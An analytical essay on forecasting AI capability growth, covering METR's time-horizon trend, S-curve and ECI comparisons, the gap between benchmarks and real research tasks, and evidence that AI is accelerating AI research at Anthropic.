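In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the estimates and enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The last column of the table below shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, at each revised doubling time, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025.

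| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Early 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | December 2026 |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better but has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

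Measurements of individual models are much less certain than the trend.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
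| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR cannot put an upper bound on a model's ability without enough tasks that the model fails. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised set have measured times, and the rest have estimates.

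These problems affect the level of the curve more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the slope on a logarithmic chart. The slope would change if, for example, METR had used stronger contractors for the harder tasks, a possibility the reanalysis could not test.

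A doubling in task length may also represent a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024. Some of the fast growth measured since 2023 may therefore result from using human time to measure progress.

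Even forecasts that assumed exponential growth have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she started from about five hours for Opus 4.5, assumed slightly less than two doublings a year, and rounded up because growth might have sped up. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

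A linear forecast would have been even lower than Cotra's. The best horizon rose from around 40 minutes at the end of 2024 to 5.3 hours at the end of 2025, and the same gain again would give about ten hours at the end of 2026. Cotra underestimated the growth rate. Starting from 5.3 hours, the 131-day doubling time gives about 37 hours after a year, and the 89-day doubling time gives about 90 hours.

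### Fitting an S-curve

METR's original paper found that an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which steepens even on a logarithmic chart. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR had dismissed S-curves too quickly. They fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

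An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. Two models released shortly before and after the fitted curve's turning point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used. The curve must therefore level off at roughly three and a half hours.

The S-curve typically missed the measured horizons by 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by 18. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is larger than a threefold error on GPT-4's horizon. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

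Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on the ability of its base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimate that base models passed their turning point in November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. In this model, growth then continues only if there is another breakthrough.

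A series of S-curves can look like an exponential. In a simplified model, a capability is the product of k technologies, each of which grows at the same rate until it saturates. Early on, the product grows k times as fast as any one of them. The multiple falls to k − 1 when the first technology saturates, then to k − 2 when the second does, and growth ends when the last one saturates. On a logarithmic chart, the slope flattens in steps, and someone who sees only one or two steps could mistake the curve for a straight line. The argument depends on no new technologies arriving, which cannot be established from the data.

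This second model's fit gives little support for it. Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which both factors grow exponentially. Its typical error was 54 minutes, three times that of METR's curve, even though METR's curve is almost a special case of it (the case with no boost from reasoning). A more flexible curve can do worse only if it was fitted to something other than the error being compared. Here the curves were fitted to predict success on individual tasks, so ranking them by their error in minutes gives little evidence about which shape is right.

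New models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the preprint, and its horizon of about 12 hours was more than three times that ceiling. Some of the gap comes from METR's revision of its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it a little above five hours, at the very bottom of Opus 4.6's range. Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, exceeds the adjusted ceiling more clearly.

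The original exponential projection was also too low. Doubling every seven months from o3's two hours gives under six hours for February 2026. The two-part model nearly coincides with that exponential until July 2026 and flattens afterwards, so only results from later models can distinguish the two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on 20 November with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau, though the two projections had been diverging for less than five months.

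Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranked the preprint first in a mock hall of fame for slowdowns predicted too early, ahead of the solar forecasts. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually but objects that we can't infer from this when one will end. He argues that a forecaster who understands the process can estimate the limit, as an engineer could for a ramjet, but that one who doesn't should assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. Under the version Alexander uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting another s. If the trend is dated from 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

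The rule's result depends on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's estimates suggest that growth sped up around 2023 or 2024. If the count starts at the beginning of 2024, the trend was just over two years old when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives nearly an even chance that growth would speed up or slow down within two more years.

### Why the ceiling stays hidden

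METR rejects S-curves, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that a curve fitted only to the early part of the growth can put the ceiling almost anywhere. The table below illustrates this fitting problem for a horizon that is 5.3 hours at the end of 2025 and initially doubles every 131 days.

| Ceiling | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 47 min | 31 hours | 102 hours | 153 hours |
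| One working year (2,000 hours) | 46 min | 36 hours | 225 hours | 930 hours |
| None | 46 min | 37 hours | 252 hours | 1,740 hours |

METR would have had to measure the 2024 time horizon to within about a minute to distinguish a curve that levels off at one month from one with no ceiling. Its actual error ranges span a factor of three or more. Even at the end of 2026, the two curves differ by only a fifth, which is well within the error for a single model. By the time they clearly separate, most of the growth that a forecaster wanted to predict will have either happened or failed to happen.

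This argument undermines both the claim that the turning point was in June 2025 and any claim that the data rule out a ceiling of a few hundred hours. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from studying what drives the growth.

### Points or minutes

The same progress looks nearly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every 130 days.

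A straight line in ECI points is consistent with exponential growth in task length measured in minutes, just as compound growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In METR's formula, the odds of success depend on ln h − ln t, the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, both on a logarithmic scale. The ECI has a similar structure, so equal gains in points multiply the odds by the same factor.

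Linear extrapolation is therefore the right method for the ECI but not for the time horizon. Adding 14 points a year to the ECI and then converting to minutes gives a compound forecast, while converting first and adding the same number of minutes each year gives a forecast that is far too low. Compounding the ECI itself would make no sense, because its zero point is arbitrary and percentage changes in it are therefore meaningless (20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C).

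The match between 130 days and METR's 131 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the exchange rate comes from models that METR had already measured and carries over any errors in those measurements. Using the exchange rate beyond the range it was fitted on is riskier still. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30–40 hours, when METR could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The slope also varies with the version of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's internal figure as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 111 days.

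The scale also affects which jumps look alarming. Mythos Preview seemed to break METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was close to the ECI trend. A model five points above that trend is only about four months early, yet its time horizon is twice as long as expected.

Some people argue that progress is linear because capability follows the logarithm of resources, and resources grow exponentially. If capability is C = a + b ln R, and resources R grow at a constant rate g, then C = a + b ln R₀ + bgt, which rises by the same amount every year. On this view, the straight line on the ECI describes progress accurately, and each further step takes a multiple of the resources the last one took.

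According to figures in the review of Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, including a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. If that growth produced the ECI's 14-point yearly rise, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 13.6 points. If companies stopped increasing the computation they use and only the gain from algorithms continued, the ECI would rise by 6.5 points a year, and the time horizon would double about every 280 days instead of every 130.

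This is a good argument about what sustains the trend, but it does not make the time horizon's growth linear. While resources keep multiplying, someone who accepts the argument should forecast the same 2.8 doublings a year as someone who calls progress exponential. They disagree about what happens if investment slows. For a company that pays for the hours of work an AI can take over, the value of progress depends more on the time horizon than on points.

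*METR Time Horizons* uses a narrower version of this argument to explain why the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget while it is a small share of that budget, but after that only about as fast as the total. AI-assisted research could offset this slowdown by speeding up progress.

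### Tasks inside AI companies

METR itself has listed ways in which benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work, including automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few penalties for a mistake. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR replies that horizons in other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

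In November 2026 Naam made a more specific criticism, using the companies' own records. Among the tasks that researchers actually gave to AI agents, the agents succeeded 80% of the time on those about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because Naam allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. The time horizons calculated from the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. *AI 2027*'s original scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

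Part of the gap comes from the human completion times. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. That would account for a factor of ten in OpenAI's 33-fold gap and leave a factor of about three, which the messiness of real requests could explain. But Naam's larger point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

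*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI's first report on the subject, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests and to group the requests by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a researcher had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

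The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. One can roughly calculate time horizons from these success rates with METR's formula if one assumes that each task's length is the geometric midpoint of its group's range.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
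| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The curve flattened (β fell from 1.0 to 0.66) because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. Still, the 80% figures agree in direction with Naam's finding.

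The 80% horizon on real requests may also be short for reasons unrelated to task length. If one request in six is too vague for anyone to fulfil, the success rate cannot exceed 83% even on the shortest tasks, and the 80% horizon will stay short however capable the agents become. Naam's adjustment addresses this, but its size is uncertain. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve. This lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem but is less realistic.

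The success of OpenAI's agents depended more on the kind of work than on seven months of progress. The agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models, an 11-fold difference in the odds of success. From March to October, the odds of success on tasks of a given length rose about threefold.

OpenAI's researchers say AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. They also credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. These are opinions rather than test results, and one of the researchers doubted that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas.

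METR's November update tested such judgement with new tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so progress on tasks that require judgement could plausibly be slower.

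### Closing a 100-fold gap

A 100-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is fewer than seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). If the horizon for real work doubles every 130 days, it will reach today's benchmark level in 2.4 years. At the same rate, making up the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would take 1.8 years. Naam acknowledges this arithmetic but argues that real-world performance is growing much more slowly.

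The next table shows how much depends on that. The benchmark horizon doubles every 130 days throughout.

| Doubling time for real work | Years to close a 33-fold gap to today's benchmark level | Years to close a 100-fold gap | 33-fold gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 days | 1.8 | 2.4 | 33-fold |
| 153 days (OpenAI, 50% success) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 59-fold |
| 260 days | 3.6 | 4.7 | 230-fold |
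| 570 days (OpenAI, 80% success) | 7.9 | 10.4 | 670-fold |

The gap is a fixed delay only in the first row. There, real work follows the benchmark curve about two years behind, so a forecaster can predict it from METR's chart. In the other rows the delay keeps growing, so a forecaster who uses the benchmark's doubling time is applying it to real tasks, where the length AI can complete grows more slowly.

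The available data do not show which row is closest. Naam's comparison covers only four months, less than one doubling even on the benchmark trend, and the calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives opposite impressions at 50% and 80%. A company that checks every result can use an agent that succeeds half the time, so the second row is the better guide to how much work it can delegate. For work that nobody will check, the last row is closer, and even 80% is probably too low a standard. Doublings can be counted only from a starting level above zero, and METR's staff accepted none of the models' attempts at designing useful evaluations, so that kind of work does not yet have a horizon to double.

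## AI that speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Projecting AI progress with a constant doubling time assumes that AI research will keep its present pace. If AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, the doubling time could shrink with each generation, and even an exponential forecast would be too low. The most detailed evidence on whether this has begun comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data in the second half of 2026.

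### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after work that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code records and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to the passages quoted by Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

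The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. A steady rise in index points already means exponential growth in task length, so the faster rise means the growth rate has increased.

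METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range than the confidence interval. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project share this view, though some disagree.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, progress without the added help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. On these figures, AI made progress in October 2026 about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution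 has grown since.

Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. They told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing on its own, although METR saw signs that AI's autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. Returns to research tend to diminish, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in some other input. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These forecasters understood compound growth but underestimated how much the growth rate would change.

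### Evidence the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

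Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In the reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

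Anthropic's earlier public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

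Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is a nonprofit and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It therefore has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

Some of the index's weaknesses would remain even with full disclosure. It consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, or whether safety work is speeding up as much as work on capabilities. The index could also err in the other direction, because METR found that it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

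The estimated acceleration depends as much on the comparison period as on the recent data. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of 1.45 times, below the confidence interval. The interval accounts for the scatter of the scores around the fitted trend but not for a badly chosen baseline.

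Unreleased models also affect the result. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of about 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. From the released models alone, a reader could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after it. With the internal models included, a jump alone no longer fits, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. That slope would be roughly 25 points a year.

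### From staff productivity to the pace of research

Other measures of AI's effect at Anthropic give much larger numbers.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Productivity reported by staff using Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Productivity reported by staff using Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Productivity reported by staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |
| Code per engineer per day, April–June 2026 compared with 2021–24 | 8 |
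| Growth of the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 |

METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. When reviewing Anthropic's previous risk report in May, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The fourfold productivity figure met the same doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

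Code output is easier to count, but it measures only quantity. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line of code is worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree.

Under a common economic formula, an eightfold increase in code can merely double research output. The formula makes output proportional to code to the power s, multiplied by all other work to the power 1 − s, where s is the share of time that researchers spend coding. If they divide their time as before and produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 8ˢ, which is exactly 2 when they spend a third of their time coding. If half of the new code is padding, useful code rises fourfold and output rises by a factor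 of only about 1.6.

Even a genuine twelvefold gain could be consistent with research that is only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share a of the necessary work m-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

1/(1 − a + a/m)

times as fast. With m at 12, the pace doubles when a is about 55%. Researchers answering a poll probably think of the tasks for which they use AI, and may overlook the days they spend waiting for an experiment to finish.

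The small gains that agents made on the NanoGPT speedrun do not measure how much AI helps a human researcher, because the agents worked without people. Measuring that would require comparing the same researchers with and without AI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

### Spending and a late breakthrough

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano read the acceleration differently. They argue that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it.

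METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more computing power for experiments or pay for better data. Anthropic had more money to spend, since its revenue grew about tenfold in 2025. METR also lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

Some of the disagreement may be about accounting. Running AI agents costs money, so if Anthropic pays for twice as many, one observer can attribute the resulting speedup to spending and another to AI. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because faster progress that depends on a growing budget will slow when the budget stops growing. If better models do more research for the same money, progress could keep speeding up on a constant budget.

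In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead be a result of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score across all companies began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend also sped up once, roughly doubling in steepness, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 change, because agents were still too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why the later change should be explained differently.

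Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

The two readings partly agree. METR accepts that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, when nostalgebraist sees the break, and attributes most of the speedup to AI only by October 2026. But a new training method can speed up progress without faster growth in computing power, so ruling out training compute as the cause does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning that might rule it out, but the public cannot check them.

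Both the public index and the internal one show Anthropic's models improving faster, which is good evidence that the speedup is real. The evidence that AI is the main cause is considerably weaker and depends mostly on trusting METR's reading of documents that it could not publish.

### A formula for feedback on the growth rate

Feedback can be written as a single equation. Let A be a measure of capability that starts at A₀, and let its growth rate depend on its own level:

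(1/A) · dA/dt = cAᵏ.

The constant c sets the initial pace, and k describes how the growth rate responds as capability rises. When k is −1, the right-hand side is c/A, so dA/dt = c and the same amount is added every year. When k is 0, the growth rate is constant and A = A₀eᶜᵗ. For any value of k other than 0, the solution is

A = A₀(1 − kcA₀ᵏt)^(−1/k).

If k is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero and A becomes infinite after 1/(kcA₀ᵏ) years. No real quantity can become infinite, so a positive k can describe only part of a technology's history. If k is between −1 and 0, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. For example, the curve is quadratic when k = −½.

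The table applies the solution to a quantity that starts at 100, with c chosen so that its initial growth rate is equivalent to 40% a year.

| k | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (linear) | 134 | 167 | 268 | 436 |
| −½ | 136 | 179 | 339 | 720 |
| 0 (exponential) | 140 | 196 | 538 | 2,893 |
| ¼ | 142 | 209 | 887 | 157,000 |

On an ordinary chart, the line for k = −1 is straight, while the curves for k = 0 and k = ¼ bend upwards and are hard to tell apart for the first two years. The differences are clearer on a logarithmic chart, where the curve for k = −1 steadily flattens, the one for k = 0 is a straight line, and the one for k = ¼ steepens until it is almost vertical shortly before the twelfth year.

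### What determines k

In the speedrun section's formula, efficiency A grows at the rate R·A^(−β), where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does part of the research, R rises with A, say in proportion to A^φ. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ−β), so k = φ − β. Progress speeds up only if better AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Progress can therefore slow down even while AI is very useful to researchers.

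Limited computing power lowers φ, which is how Imas and Garicano's explanation fits into the formula. Suppose research effort is Lˢ·C^(1−s), where L is the work of people and AI together and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI multiplies L in proportion to A and C stays fixed, φ equals s. With s at one half, progress speeds up when β is below one half and slows when β is higher. If the company buys more chips, C and the growth rate both rise, but this effect comes from spending and would occur even if AI did no research.

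Tasks that still need people set a limit too. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would be at most five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. As the speedup approaches that limit, further improvements in AI add almost nothing to R, so φ falls towards zero and k towards −β. The limit rises only when AI takes over more kinds of work. k is therefore unlikely to stay constant for long, since it will fall as each bottleneck starts to limit research and recover when researchers find a way around it.

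METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found no evidence of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

Anthropic's index provides a rough test of the formula. Because index points act as a logarithmic scale, a constant positive k would increase the slope by the same factor with each point gained. The index rose by about 24 points between March 2024 and October 2025, and by 29 in the following year. If one value of k explained the whole increase in pace, the slope should already have risen by more than half during the first period. But nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's trend as roughly straight before and after the break, though the data are sparse and noisy.

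A sudden step fits a single advance in method, which raises c and leaves k at zero. It could also come from feedback that began only once AI agents were good enough to help much with research. The slope over the coming year should help distinguish these explanations. An advance in method would leave it at about 29 points a year, while strong feedback would push it higher.

### Holding the growth rate constant

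A forecaster who compounds at a constant percentage while the growth rate is rising repeats the mistake of linear extrapolation one level up.

Suppose a quantity doubles every six months, and a forecaster who assumes that rate will continue predicts that it will reach 16 times its starting level in two years. If the doubling time instead falls to three months after the first year, the quantity doubles twice in the first year and four times in the second, reaching 64 times its starting level. The forecast is a quarter of the actual level, even though the forecaster started from the right rate and compounded it correctly. Linear extrapolation is easy to spot on a logarithmic chart, but this error is not, because steady doubling appears as a straight line.

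In October 2025, someone who extended the old trend in Anthropic's index would have expected a gain of about 15 points over the next year, which was 14 points too low. If the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling in task length also applies to Anthropic's version of the index, the forecast task length was six to seven times too short.

Forecasts that let the growth rate rise are extremely sensitive to assumptions about that rise. The table uses the same rule of thumb to project Anthropic's index for two more years.

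| Pace of the index | Points gained in two years | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 15 a year | 31 | 70 |
| Stays at 29 a year | 58 | 3,100 |
| Rises 1.9-fold each year | 160 | 4 billion |

In the last row, a four-hour task becomes one of almost two million years. Either the rule of thumb or the rising pace would break down long before that. But the pace could still rise for a few more months, and even that would make the first row's forecast far too low.

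### Mistaking a temporary rise for a lasting one

The opposite error is to assume that a short burst of faster progress will continue. Suppose the quantity doubles every six months for the first year, and then a one-off change makes it double every three months. The change lasts half a year, after which the old rate returns. The quantity reaches 32 times its starting level after two years and 128 times after three. A forecaster who expected the faster doubling to last would have predicted 64 and 1,024 times, so the three-year forecast would be eight times too high.

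Claude Mythos Preview made this mistake tempting. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of normal progress in two months, and considers whether this was the start of a faster trend. Continuing at four times the normal pace would have added about 60 points to the index in a year. Even METR's estimate, which includes several stronger models, is less than half that.

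Todd raised the possibility that Mythos was a single data point, improved by an increase in training compute that could not continue. Todd also thought AI assistance was probably too small to explain the jump. In an internal survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one considered the model good enough to replace an entry-level research scientist. METR's later finding counts against training compute as the cause of the acceleration over the whole year, though an increase in compute could still have helped one model.

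Anthropic's revenue gives a clearer example, because the outcome is known. Todd calculates that it tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. Annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and growth at the first-quarter rate would have brought it to around $170–240 billion in September. The actual figure was about $65 billion, which implies that growth after March had slowed to roughly sixfold a year. Todd had doubted that the first-quarter rate could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.
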